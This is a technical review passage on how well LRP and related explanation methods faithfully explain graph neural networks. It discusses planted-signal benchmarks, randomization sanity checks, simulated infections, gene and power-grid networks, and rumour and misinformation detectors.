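Most of these repairs test a different model from the one that labelled the account, which is a problem when testing faithfulness. Suppose two neighbours, B and C, provide the same evidence and the original model uses only B. A model retrained without B can use C and do just as well, so B will look unimportant. Retraining therefore shows whether the removed part held information that no other part could replace, not what the original model relied on. Varying the features avoids this problem only if the replacement values are realistic. Drawing them from other accounts in the same graph is a sensible start, although combining one person's age with another's posting habits may also produce an unrealistic account.

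### When the planted answer is wrong

Researchers can test an explanation on artificial data by planting a pattern that determines the label, training a model, and checking whether the explanation finds the pattern. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) challenged this practice because the model may base its prediction on something other than the planted pattern.

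If researchers plant a ring of accounts that repost one another, label its members as spreaders, and happen to make them all newly created, the model may learn to use only account age. A faithful explanation would then point to age and score badly against the planted ring, while a method that highlights every dense cluster, whatever the model does, would score well.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes several ways that testing explanations against a planted pattern can mislead. The model may not rely on the pattern, or it may be a weak predictor that uses a different rationale. Some benchmarks are also so easy that picking nodes or edges at random recovers the pattern. The paper compared eight explanation methods on data designed to avoid these faults, and they did poorly on graphs where the planted explanation was large. This matters for misinformation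 networks because the evidence against an account may be spread over dozens of neighbours.

A planted pattern can also contain more than the model uses. A popular benchmark for node classification attaches small "house" shapes to a random graph and counts the whole house as the correct explanation. If the model uses only part of the house, an explanation that marks only that part will lose points for omitting the unused links. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes common pitfalls in generating synthetic data, choosing evaluation metrics and presenting explanations.

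Planted patterns are still useful for testing explanations if researchers first check that the model depends on them. One check is to delete the pattern. If the model's score barely changes, the pattern can't be used to judge explanations. Another is to vary the pattern while keeping every other cue the same, for example by giving the accounts inside and outside the ring the same range of ages. In a simulated spreading process, researchers can also compare the model's accuracy with the best any model could reach. If the two are close, a mismatch between the explanation and the planted pattern is unlikely to be due to a weak model, but the model may still be relying on a different cue that works equally well.

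### Do the scores depend on the later layers?

Another test changes the model instead of the data. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and checking whether its explanations change. If the explanations stay the same while the predictions become nonsense, they can't be describing how the model makes its predictions.

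Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several forms of LRP fail this test on image classifiers, and proposed a reason. LRP multiplies one matrix of shares per layer:

$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R_{\text{output}}$$

Under the z⁺ rule, the matrices that pass relevance back through the layers have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form $c\,\gamma^{T}$. Multiplying this by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^{T}v)\,c$, a multiple of $c$. The later layers can then scale the whole explanation, but they can't change which inputs stand out.

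Suppose, for example, that account B supplies 60 percent of the positive evidence to one neuron and 50 percent to another, and account C supplies the rest. The z⁺ rule will give B between 50 and 60 percent of the relevance, however the later layers weigh the two neurons. If two neurons in the next layer divide their relevance between these in the proportions 70 to 30 and 40 to 60, the range narrows to between 54 and 57 percent, and every further layer narrows it again. The basic rule has no such limit. It can give B and C shares of 3 and −2 at one neuron and −2 and 3 at the other, so the later layers determine which account receives more relevance.

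Sixt and colleagues used 200 images for each of three networks. With the affected rules, explanations of the correct class and of a random other class were almost identical. They also sent two random sets of relevance backward through the same trained network, and the results pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in most cases. Even in a network with six layers, the z⁺ rule produced a median cosine similarity above 0.999999.

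The LRP rules differ in how far this objection applies to them:

| Rule | Result for image networks |
|---|---|
| Basic | Not affected, because it equals gradient times input |
| Z⁺ (alpha-beta with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) | Strongly affected |
| Alpha-beta with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | Affected |
| Basic rule near the output, alpha-beta below | Affected wherever alpha-beta applies |
| w² | Affected in theory, because its shares are never negative |

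Excitation backpropagation, which Pope and colleagues adapted to graphs, uses the z⁺ rule and has the same weakness. The epsilon rule with a tiny $\epsilon$ should behave like the basic rule. The gamma rule, which GNN-LRP normally uses, lies between the basic rule and z⁺, so the risk presumably grows with $\gamma$. In the gene networks of Higgins and colleagues, alpha-beta and z⁺ also missed the planted signal most often, although this alone doesn't show that they ignored the later layers.

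Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP, which several of them had helped to invent, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that changing a model should change its explanations, but argue that the size of the change is a poor measure of quality. The test favours noisy methods, since two random heatmaps have nothing in common and so score very well. Randomising the last layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers ignore part of an image, such as a lake, that part should stay irrelevant however the later layers change. In networks with skip connections, even the predictions can stay similar after one layer is randomised, and a faithful explanation should then stay similar too.

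Binder and colleagues also compared methods by covering the most relevant parts of 1,000 images with a blurred copy. Several forms of LRP did substantially better than the gradient methods, although they had done worse in the randomisation test. The researchers conclude that randomisation should be used to check whether explanations respond to the model at all, not to rank methods.

This is a good answer to anyone who ranks methods by the randomisation test, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Sixt and colleagues didn't alter the model when they compared two classes or sent random relevance backward, so those results can't depend on how much of the model survived randomisation. If an explanation looks the same for "spreader" and "not a spreader", a moderator can't learn from it which neighbours counted against the account. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions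 through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading such explanations as showing which input information the model used, not as scoring each input. On that reading, a z⁺ result might still show which information the model used, but using it to rank accounts would be risky.

Both papers tested only image networks, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the test for LRP on a GNN. The effect should be weaker in a GNN with two or three layers, because each layer narrows the range by a limited amount. The test also needs care on graphs. In the four-account example, the second layer has a single weight. Changing it from 1 to 3 triples the logit and every account's relevance but leaves the ranking the same under every rule. The unchanged ranking is correct, because the layer only rescales. Randomising weights also does not change the graph, so an account too far away to reach A keeps a relevance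 of zero, and an account with many routes to A will often keep a high one.

### Checking one account's explanation

No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful, but a few inexpensive checks can catch most serious failures. To check why a model labelled account A a spreader:

1. Write down the logit, the rule and its settings. Add up the relevances and the share that went to biases. With a rule that conserves relevance, a total that differs from the logit means there is a mistake in the code.
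2. Remove the highest-ranked account in the way that matches the score. For node scores, replace its features. For walk scores, block its messages and keep the other link weights fixed. Compare the change in the logit with the relevance, then repeat with the top few accounts together.
3. Remove the same number of neighbours at random, many times, choosing ones with about as many links. If this lowers the score just as much, the ranking has found nothing special about the top accounts.
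4. Delete the accounts from the graph and recompute the link weights. If the result is very different, report both, because part of the account's effect comes from how many links it adds.
5. Explain the opposite class, and explain A again after randomising the last layer. If the ranking never changes, find out whether the layer only rescales the scores or the rule is ignoring it.
6. Repeat the explanation with the basic rule and with a moderate $\gamma$. Don't name an account as the main reason for the label if it comes first under only one of them.

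## Does LRP recover a spreading process whose rules are known?

In a simulation, the researcher sets the rule by which something spreads, so explanations can be checked against that rule. The closest published match to classifying accounts in a misinformation network is a simulated infection. In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) trained a GNN on a node classification task, predicting who would be sick after one step of the infection, and explained its predictions for individual people. LRP mostly highlighted the right contacts, but the evidence is a handful of worked cases.

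### One step of an infection

Each node is a person, who is sick or healthy and may be immune. Each link has a direction and is either virtual or in person. A sick person infects everyone they have an in-person link to, except those who are immune.

The training set had 100,000 random graphs of up to 30 people, and the test graphs had up to 60. All came from the Barabási–Albert model, which adds people one at a time and tends to link them to those who already have many links, so a few become hubs, as on social media.

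Baldassarre and Azizpour coded yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. LRP always gives zero relevance to a feature with the value 0, so this coding lets it assign relevance to a fact such as "not virtual". Each person also has two random features and each link has one, and a good explanation should ignore all of them. The model has a single layer of message passing, which is enough for a one-step infection. Unlike a plain GCN, it uses link features, so LRP can assign relevance to links as well as people.

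They compared LRP with two gradient methods, sensitivity analysis (a form of saliency) and guided backpropagation, which also discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

### An infected, an uninfected and an immune person

In the main example, people 0 to 3 are sick at the start, and people 4 and 11 are immune. The network predicted everyone's state correctly. Positive relevance counts toward "sick" and negative relevance toward "healthy".

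| Person | What happened | Positive relevance | Negative relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Caught the infection from person 2 | Person 2 is sick; the link from 2 is in person | Person 7 is healthy; the link from 7 is virtual |
| 13 | Stayed healthy | Person 2 is sick | Person 13 started healthy; contact 5 is healthy; the link from 2 is virtual |
| 4 | Immune, stayed healthy | Weak contributions from contacts | Mostly person 4's own features |

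The explanation for person 13 follows the rule closely. A sick contact counts toward infection, and the virtual link counts against it. For person 4, guided backpropagation highlights a sick contact but not the immunity, because immunity lowers the score and the method discards negative gradients.

Person 7's negative relevance is harder to justify. Under the rule, one sick in-person contact is enough, so a healthy contact makes no difference to person 10. Either the network treats healthy contacts as weak evidence against infection, or LRP's scores misrepresent the network. Changing person 7's features and running the network again would help settle which is true, but Baldassarre and Azizpour report no such test.

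### The printed rule and the code

The appendix gives this formula for the epsilon rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+ + b_k^+ + \epsilon}\;R_k$$

The formula keeps only positive products, like the z⁺ rule, so it can't have produced the figures. None of its fractions is negative, so each share of relevance must have the same sign as the score or be zero. In the figures, person 10 has a positive score and some negative relevance, and person 13 has a negative score and some positive relevance.

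The released code contains the ordinary epsilon rule, which keeps the sign of every product, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Anyone repeating the experiment should follow the code.

Both versions set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-16}$, which is too small to affect the scores, so the code in effect applies the basic rule. Since the network uses ReLU, LRP then equals gradient times input. The informative features are all +1 or −1, so their LRP scores have exactly the same size as their plain gradients and can differ only in sign.

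Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP's explanations more natural than those of sensitivity analysis. The gradient for person 13's own health is positive, because being "more sick" would raise the score. LRP multiplies this gradient by −1, and the result means that being healthy lowered the score. LRP's explanation is easier to read, but both methods found the same feature with the same strength.

### Two sick contacts

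When a person has two sick in-person contacts, the explanation depends on how the graph neural network aggregates messages. Suppose each sick in-person contact sends a message of 1 and everyone else sends 0. With maximum aggregation, the person receives 1, and LRP assigns all of it to one contact. With sum aggregation, the person receives 2, and LRP assigns 1 to each contact.

In the experiment, LRP and both gradient methods also identified only one of two sick neighbours when the network used maximum aggregation, but they identified both when it used sum aggregation. Identifying only one may be faithful to the network, since a maximum passes on a single value, but it is a poor guide to how the infection spread. If that neighbour had been healthy, the other would have led to the same prediction.

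Sum aggregation can also fail, because enough sick contacts can outweigh immunity. Suppose each sick contact adds 1 to the score and immunity subtracts 3. An immune person with two sick contacts scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the network correctly predicts that they stay healthy. With four sick contacts, the score is 4 − 3 = +1, and the network predicts an infection that the rule forbids. Under maximum aggregation, the score is 1 − 3 = −2 however many contacts are sick.

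The sum network made this error for an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours, but the maximum network did not. This may be because the released settings allow at most 10 percent of people in a training graph to be sick, or three out of 30, so the sum network never had to learn that immunity outweighs a large number of sick contacts. A classifier trained on ordinary accounts could fail in the same way on an account with thousands of connections.

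One existing remedy replaces the maximum with a smoother function, the $L_p$ norm, when passing relevance back. Each contact's share is then proportional to its message raised to the power $p$. This credits both sick contacts, but it can also credit many irrelevant ones. If two contacts each send 1, a thousand each send 0.1, and $p = 2$, the thousand together get five sixths of the relevance. Baldassarre and Azizpour instead propose a search that divides relevance only among contacts that would have led to a similar prediction if chosen as the maximum.

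### What a few cases leave open

The paper describes its analysis as case-based, and the detailed figures cover six situations in four small graphs. They show that LRP can recover the infection rule, but not how often it does. The paper reports no total for the relevance assigned to the random features, no comparison with a random ranking and no deletion test.

A one-layer network also can't show whether LRP recovers a route, because the only other accounts that affect a prediction are direct contacts. Nothing in it corresponds to D's influence on A through B in the four-account example.

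A stronger test would need little extra work. The rule determines which contacts could have infected a given person, so a program could check all the test graphs and count how often LRP ranks one of those contacts first. The simulated disease and four-layer GCN that Xiong and colleagues used to time their walk search would allow a similar count for longer routes.

### Planted signals in gene networks

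Higgins and colleagues did measure how well explanations match a known signal, though for graph classification in biology. Their artificial networks have 8 to 12 genes, each with one number for its activity, and a three-layer GNN assigns each network one of two labels. They planted four kinds of signal and measured how much of each explanation's relevance, whether positive or negative, fell on the genes that carried the signal. The GNNs classified every test network correctly.

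| Signal | What determines the label | Even split | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP, epsilon rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | One gene | 12.5% | 27% | 65% | 17% | 65% |
| Hub | A central gene and, more strongly, its neighbours | varies | 77% | 93% | 68% | 92% |
| Pathway | The average of five connected genes | 42% | 46% | 73% | 50% | 72% |
| Cascade | Five genes in a chain, with rising weights | 42% | 50% | 78% | 48% | 77% |

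The "even split" column shows the score for an explanation that gives every gene the same relevance. On pathways and cascades, saliency and GNNExplainer barely beat that score. LRP and integrated gradients did much better on this spread-out evidence, which is encouraging for misinformation networks.

LRP and integrated gradients never differ by more than about one percentage point because they are closely related mathematically. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the inputs toward zero by the same factor doesn't change the gradient, so integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline equals gradient times input. The basic LRP rule gives the same result. The networks in this experiment have biases, which can cause small differences, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether LRP is the better method.

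A large share of relevance doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. On the needle task, saliency put 27 percent of its relevance on the right gene but ranked that gene first in every test network. LRP put 65 percent there and ranked it first in 70 percent of the networks. If a moderator will look at only one account, the ranking matters more than the share of relevance.

LRP's results also depended heavily on which trained model it explained. Higgins and colleagues used separately trained networks to compare LRP rules, and epsilon and gamma generally did best. On those networks, the epsilon rule's share was 89 percent for pathways and 87 percent for cascades, compared with 72 and 77 percent on the other set. Both sets had perfect accuracy on these tasks. A study that explains a single trained model can therefore make LRP look considerably better or worse than it usually is.

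Nothing spreads in a cascade, despite the name. The researchers set each gene's activity directly from the label, and a model could probably classify most of these networks by adding up the activities and ignoring the links. The benchmark therefore tests whether LRP finds where the evidence is, but not whether it can trace how something travelled.

### Relevance beside a hub

Higgins and colleagues then trained a GNN to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue, again a graph classification task. The graph links proteins that interact, and the node features are the activity of the corresponding genes. They examined four well-known cancer genes that are hubs in this graph, with hundreds or thousands of neighbours each. They concluded that relevance is low at the hub, peaks among its direct neighbours and then declines, a pattern they call the "eye of the storm".

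The LRP results only partly support this. The table gives the ratio of average relevance inside each hub's neighbourhood to average relevance outside it, so a ratio above 1 means relevance is concentrated around the hub.

| Hub gene | Ratio, integrated gradients | Ratio, LRP | Hub genes in LRP's top 50 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR1 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 7 | 2.3 |
| MYC | 11.2 | 2.5 | 9 | 5.3 |
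| TP53 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 9 | 5.3 |
| BRCA1 | 4.4 | 0.64 | 1 | 2.0 |

The text gives LRP's range as 1.6 to 2.9, which leaves out BRCA1. LRP's average relevance was higher two steps from that gene (0.0028) than among its direct neighbours (0.0010). Even for the other three genes, a randomly chosen gene from outside the neighbourhood had more relevance than one from inside about 62 percent of the time, so a few very relevant neighbours must have raised the averages.

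The hubs' low relevance scores may be an artefact. Integrated gradients gave all four hubs an average relevance of exactly zero, and LRP gave BRCA1 the same. Saliency, which doesn't multiply by the input, gave ESR1 and TP53 clearly positive scores, so the model did respond to them. The most likely explanation is that these genes' activity values entered the model as zeros, or that their scores were missing and became zeros later. Before concluding that a prominent account matters less than its followers, an analyst should check that its features were recorded.

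A gene's number of links explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in how strongly LRP's relevance gathered around it, compared with 20 percent for integrated gradients. So in this network, at least, LRP was not simply finding well-connected genes.

### How far away influential nodes lie

A third simulation concerns power grids. Generators and consumers have to stay synchronized, and a disturbance at one of them can desynchronize the grid. Researchers simulate many disturbances at each node and record how often the grid recovers. *Toward Dynamic Stability Assessment of Power Grid Topologies using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) used 10,000 disturbances per node to create its training data. Its best GNN predicted about 95 percent of the recovery probabilities to within 0.1.

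Raum, Schnake and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for analyzing the decision of GNNs at predicting dynamic stability*, applied LRP and GNN-LRP to models that predict a probability for each node, a task close to node classification. They found that nodes beyond the direct neighbours strongly influence the predictions, with slightly different patterns for stable and unstable nodes. They also summed relevance to score each node's contribution to stability, and these scores correlated with some standard network measures.

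The equations behind these simulations are known, but they don't directly show which nodes make another node unstable. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026) therefore object, in *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, that the study did not check its explanations against known causes of failure. One could do so by changing the nodes with the highest relevance, running the simulation again, and seeing whether stability changes as the scores suggest.

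Sadric and colleagues used gradient methods and Shapley values instead of LRP on their own, more realistic grids, and found that influence declined with distance. The two results may be compatible. If a node has 4 direct neighbours with a relevance of 1 each and 12 second-degree neighbours with 0.5 each, relevance per node falls with distance, but the total rises from 4 to 6. A statement about how far influence reaches should specify whether it refers to single nodes or to all nodes at that distance.

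Sadric and colleagues also found that their model relied mainly on each node's equipment type and made little use of the measured power flows. A misinformation classifier might similarly learn which kinds of account tend to share false stories, but little about how the stories spread. *Instability in Complex Oscillator Networks* (2024) reports that models that predict stability accurately can fail on networks unlike those they were trained on.

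### From infections to false claims

These experiments give some reason to trust LRP when a model adds up evidence from neighbours and the features record everything that matters. The spread of false claims probably fits these conditions less well. One sick contact is enough to infect someone, but a person may share a claim only after seeing it several times.

Suppose people share a claim once at least two of their contacts have shared it. If $s$ is the number of contacts who have, a small network can reproduce this rule exactly:

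$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$$

| Contacts who shared | Score | Relevance of each, basic rule | Relevance of each, z⁺ in the first layer | Fall in score without one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

With three contacts, the basic rule gives none of them any relevance and assigns the whole score to the biases. This is correct in the narrow sense that no single contact was necessary, but a moderator would see no sign that exposure contributed to the label. The z⁺ rule divides the score equally among the three contacts, which is closer to what most people would want to know. The LRP rules that did best in the gene networks may not be the most useful for this spreading process.

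In the infection graphs, being sick did not affect who was connected to whom. But people on social media often follow others who share their views, so a model can predict that an account will share a false story because its contacts resemble those of known spreaders, even if none of the account's contacts passed the story on. LRP would give those contacts high relevance, just as it does for contacts who spread an infection.

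In real data the spreading rule is unknown, so a surprising explanation could mean that the model is wrong, that LRP is wrong, or that the claim spread in a surprising way. Researchers could separate these possibilities with more demanding simulations that require repeated exposure before an account shares a claim, let accounts choose contacts who agree with them, and hide some of the links. They could then record when LRP stops ranking the true sources first.

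## What have explanations shown on real rumour and misinformation data?

No published study appears to have used LRP to explain why a model labelled a particular account or post in a real misinformation network. Rath and colleagues' model, SCARLET, does label accounts, but they explain its predictions with attention weights. A small neural network computes these weights from measures of trust between accounts, and the weights replace the plain links in the GCN's adjacency matrix. They show how strongly the model weights each neighbour's message, but not how that message affected the score. For example, a neighbour with a weight of 0.8 contributes nothing if all its features are zero.

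Other researchers have applied LRP to real rumours, but their models label whole reply trees rather than individual accounts or posts. The closest match to this report's topic is a study of fake news whose nodes are news events.

### News events that share an audience

*Relevance Propagation Through Deep Conditional Random Fields* (Yang, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2023) extended LRP to conditional random fields, which adjust the prediction for each item using the items connected to it. Yang and colleagues tested the method on the deep mean field network (DMFN), a fake news detector. Nguyen, Do and colleagues introduced DMFN in *Fake News Detection using Deep Markov Random Fields* (2019) for graphs in which each node is a news event together with all the tweets about it, and the weight of each edge is the number of users who engaged with both events.

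This is node classification on real misinformation data, but the edges record shared audiences, not how a story spread. An explanation can therefore point to another event but not to the account that passed a story on.

DMFN first estimates the probability that an event is fake from the event's own features. It then revises all the probabilities together over several rounds. With two labels, fake ($F$) and true ($T$), the update rule of Nguyen and colleagues simplifies to

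$$\ln\frac{q_k^F}{q_k^T} = \ln\frac{p_k^F}{p_k^T} + \lambda\sum_l a_{kl}\,(q_l^F - q_l^T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimate for event $k$ based on its own features, $q$ is a revised probability, $a_{kl}$ is the number of users that events $k$ and $l$ share, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the neighbours.

Suppose an event's own features give it a 40 percent chance of being fake, and it shares 20 users with an event that is 90 percent likely to be fake. With $\lambda = 0.05$, its own features contribute −0.41 to the log-odds and the neighbour contributes $0.05 \times 20 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The neighbour therefore raises the chance of being fake to 60 percent, which changes the label from real to fake. If the two events shared 100 users, the neighbour would contribute 4 and the chance would be 97 percent. A GCN's normalisation weakens signals passing through well-connected nodes, but this model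 has no equivalent step.

After one round, the contributions are easy to identify. Later rounds are harder because the neighbour's probability already reflects the event's own features, so part of what the neighbour sends back is the event's own evidence. Only a method that follows routes through the graph, as GNN-LRP does, would show this.

Each round also ends in a softmax function. LRP can usually avoid the softmax by starting from the logit, but here each softmax output feeds into the next round, so LRP has to pass through it. Yang and colleagues derived a rule for these layers with deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each step by a linear function around a reference point and uses the function's terms as the inputs' shares of the relevance. They tested the method by deleting or inserting the inputs ranked in the top K percent, and report that it beat the baselines. This is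 evidence that the method finds inputs the model uses, but it doesn't show whether those inputs are mostly an event's own features or its neighbours.

Nguyen and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, the weight given to an event's neighbours, on a separate split of data from the Chinese platform Weibo. The model scored 0.958 with $\lambda = 0.005$, 0.960 with 0.05 and 0.949 with 0.5. The first tenfold increase in the neighbours' weight therefore raised the score by only 0.002, which suggests that the predictions depend mostly on an event's own features. However, those features include an average embedding of the users who engaged with the event, alongside two encodings of the text, so an explanation that attributes a prediction to the event's own features could still be attributing it to those users.

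### Which posts make a thread look like a rumour?

Chin, Lim and Lee used a modified form of LRP in *RumourGraphXplainer* to study two graph classifiers that label whole reply trees: Bi-GCN, with its top-down and bottom-up networks, and EBGCN, a variant that learns the edge weights in its second layer. They compared LRP with Grad-CAM and a contrastive form of excitation backpropagation on trees of at least 20 posts. Of these trees, 1,799 came from PHEME, a collection of Twitter threads about nine news events, and 1,294 came from the Twitter15 and Twitter16 datasets.

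For each tree, they listed the quarter of posts with the highest relevance for each class and measured how far the lists overlapped. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of posts on both lists by the number on either. Two random quarters of a 20-post tree would score about 0.15. These are the results for Bi-GCN on PHEME:

| Classes compared | LRP, top-down | Grad-CAM, top-down | LRP, bottom-up | Grad-CAM, bottom-up |
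|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rumour and false rumour | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| False and true rumour | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| False and unverified rumour | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| True and unverified rumour | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

LRP picked almost the same posts to explain "false rumour" as to explain "true rumour". A moderator could learn from such a list why the model classified the thread as a rumour, but not why it classified the rumour as false. Chin and colleagues conclude that most of the networks struggle to learn distinct features for the three kinds of rumour. LRP could also be responsible, since Sixt and colleagues found that some LRP rules give nearly the same result for every class of image. The low overlap with non-rumours shows that LRP responded to the class in at least one case. But Grad-CAM showed much larger differences between the rumour classes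 in the bottom-up network, so it remains unclear whether LRP is responsible. Repeating the analysis with the basic LRP rule would help answer this.

Chin and colleagues also tried to separate the contribution of text from that of structure. To measure the contribution of text, they kept only the relevance that passes through each post's link to itself. In the first layer of the four-account example, this is 1 of the 5 units (−1 from A, 1 from B and 1 from C). The other 4 units pass along links between accounts, but they also come from content, namely the flagged posts of B, C and D. Likewise, in a reply tree, relevance that passes along a link comes from the neighbour's text. The split therefore shows whose text mattered, but not whether text mattered more than structure.

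Their score for a link adds up the link's weights in both layers, plus the second-layer weights of the links that follow it, without considering what passed along any of them. If D had shared no flagged posts, the relevance of the walk D→B→A would fall from 2 to 0, but a score of this kind for the link from D to B would stay the same. Bi-GCN also adds information from the source post to every node in the second layer, and Chin and colleagues treat these additions as constants, so the source post may matter more than its text score suggests.

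To test more directly how much structure matters, Chin and colleagues deleted edges or gave them all the same weight, then recomputed the explanations. The lists of top posts mostly stayed the same in Bi-GCN's top-down network but changed considerably in EBGCN's. In both bottom-up networks, deleting edges changed the lists, but setting every weight to 0.5 or 2 hardly did. They infer that the bottom-up networks rely mainly on each post's own text. Part of the stability under changed weights may come from the shape of the trees, because a reply that nobody answered receives nothing from neighbours in a bottom-up network, whatever the weights are.

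They also compared the top posts with the posts most central to the tree. In Bi-GCN's top-down network, the overlap with the posts that drew the most direct replies was 0.85 for all four classes, measured this time as a share of the shorter list. One might expect the classes to differ here if the model had learned that rumours spread differently from other news. But the list of posts with many replies can be very short, because most replies get no replies. If it contains only the source post, the overlap is perfect whenever the source post ranks in the top quarter. Short lists might also explain why the lists for non-rumours and false rumours barely overlap, even though two lists that each contain 85 percent of a third must have at least 70 percent of it in common.

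Chin and colleagues conclude that these models, especially EBGCN, owe their performance to text rather than patterns of spread. This may well be right, since Karn and Jensen found that scrambling the edges barely reduced accuracy on GossipCop. But Chin and colleagues compared lists of important posts, and a change in a list, or the lack of one, doesn't show whether the predictions got worse. Measuring accuracy after each change to the graph would give stronger evidence about performance.

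### From posts to words

Knowing that a post is relevant doesn't show which of its words mattered. Relevance scores for the post's features usually don't either, because the features are numbers in a text embedding and have no separate meanings. Chin and colleagues used 768 of these numbers per post on PHEME. Contrastive token LRP (CT-LRP), a method for rumour detectors that label whole reply trees, passes relevance from the tree's label to the posts and then from each post to its tokens, which are words or parts of words.

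The contrastive part of CT-LRP filters out words that also support other classes. Suppose "hoax" has a relevance of 2 for "false rumour" and 0.1 for "true rumour", while "police" has 1.5 for both. Plain token-level LRP would list both words as reasons for the label "false rumour". CT-LRP is meant to remove "police", because it helps explain why the thread looks like a rumour but not why it looks false. The lists of posts from Bi-GCN did not show this distinction.

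CT-LRP generally had high fidelity in tests on several GNNs, including EBGCN, and three public rumour datasets, including PHEME and Weibo, but plain token-level LRP did better in some comparisons. This could be because CT-LRP filters out words that support every class. Such words also raise the logit of the class being explained, so keeping them improves the score if fidelity measures the fall in that logit. In that case, the explanation with lower fidelity can be more useful to a moderator.

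The comparison with older methods is less convincing, because it compares removing words with removing whole posts. In a thread of 20 posts with 15 words each, three posts might each contain one decisive word. A word-level method can remove this evidence by deleting three words, or 1 percent of the text, while a post-level method that found the same evidence has to delete three posts, or 15 percent. Deleting a post also removes its links. A fairer baseline would delete randomly chosen words from the highest-ranked posts, which would show how much the word scores add.

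Some of the models being explained were poor. With the pooling used in the tests, the four-class models for PHEME were only about 42 percent accurate. In the version of PHEME that Nguyen and colleagues used, 3,830 of 5,802 threads are non-rumours, so always guessing "non-rumour" on data like that would be right 66 percent of the time. Even a faithful explanation of a model this weak highlights words that are little help in recognising a rumour.

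The published formulas and figures also have problems. A model has to pool a tree's posts to label the tree, and the printed rules for passing relevance back through mean and max pooling do not appear to conserve relevance. An error that scaled every post in a tree by the same factor would not change the ranking, but one that treated posts differently would carry over to the scores of their words. One combined score, for token-level LRP with EBGCN on Weibo, also doesn't match the factors it should combine. Anyone using the method should check the code and recompute the scores before relying on small differences between methods.

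Some researchers explain the text separately from the graph. *Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection* (2026) applies LIME to 2,000 random tweets for each text classifier. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's predictions on altered copies of an input, and the paper measures how much of the resulting explanation falls on words other than the obvious keywords. Four GNNs then analyse a graph of tweets separately. The LIME explanations can show whether a text classifier uses context, but not how a GNN weighs a tweet's words against its neighbours in the graph.

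### Which users does the model rely on?

In *Unveiling Misinformation Spread with Graph Neural Networks*, Martirano and Comito studied node classification and used the explanations to rank users. Their graph attention network labels claims in MuMiN and news articles in PolitiFact as real or fake. The MuMiN graph has 2,168 claims and 153,168 users, and the PolitiFact graph has 696 articles and 169,106 users. The model uses ordinary links, such as "posted" and "mentions", and meta-paths, shortcuts that join two nodes through several others. One meta-path joins two claims if the same user tweeted about both, much like the shared audiences in DMFN.

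The explainer is called GNN-Explainer, but it uses a different method, integrated gradients, run through the Captum software library. Each user gets two scores, one from the user's features and one from the user's links.

In both datasets, most of the 100 top-ranked users were spreaders of fake news, whether the ranking came from the explainer or from measures of position in the network. For MuMiN this is weak evidence, because about 95 percent of its claims are misinformation, so a random sample of users would probably be mostly fake-news spreaders too. The PolitiFact result is more interesting, since the larger communities there mostly share real news. But Martirano and Comito label users by the news they discuss, so someone who often debunks false stories could count as a spreader, as in the data Siddique and colleagues examined.

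A high score also doesn't show which label the account supported. An account whose tweets help the model recognise real news can score as high as one whose tweets help it recognise fake news. Ranking suspected spreaders would require keeping the sign of each contribution and using only claims that the model labelled fake.

*Who Drives Misinformation?* (Martirano, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compares the same explainer's ranking of users with a ranking by how confident the model is about each user. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings and the Jaccard similarity of their top halves. Two random halves would have a similarity of one third.

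| Rankings compared | PolitiFact: correlation | PolitiFact: top halves | MuMiN: correlation | MuMiN: top halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer (features) and confidence (entropy) | −0.001 | 0.333 | −0.031 | 0.313 |
| Explainer (links) and confidence (entropy) | −0.003 | 0.331 | −0.012 | 0.323 |
| Explainer (features) and explainer (links) | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.184 | 0.384 |
| Confidence (entropy) and confidence (least confidence) | 0.319 | 0.431 | 0.815 | 0.719 |

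The top halves of the explainer and confidence rankings overlap only as much as chance would produce, though Martirano and colleagues see moderate agreement there. A third measure, which gives more weight to the top of each list, is about 0.94 for these pairs of rankings. Their correlation is practically zero, so a high value on this measure seems easy to reach.

The low agreement may come from the confidence rankings rather than the explainer. The researchers trained the model to label claims and articles, so its confidence about a user has no clear meaning. The rankings also seem to contain an error. With two classes, entropy and least confidence both depend only on the probability of the more likely class, and both fall as it rises. They should therefore rank users identically, but their correlation on PolitiFact is 0.319.

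The disagreement within the explainer matters more in practice. On MuMiN, the ranking of users by their features had a correlation of only 0.184 with the ranking by their links. A moderator who asked which users the model relied on would get two quite different lists from the same method.

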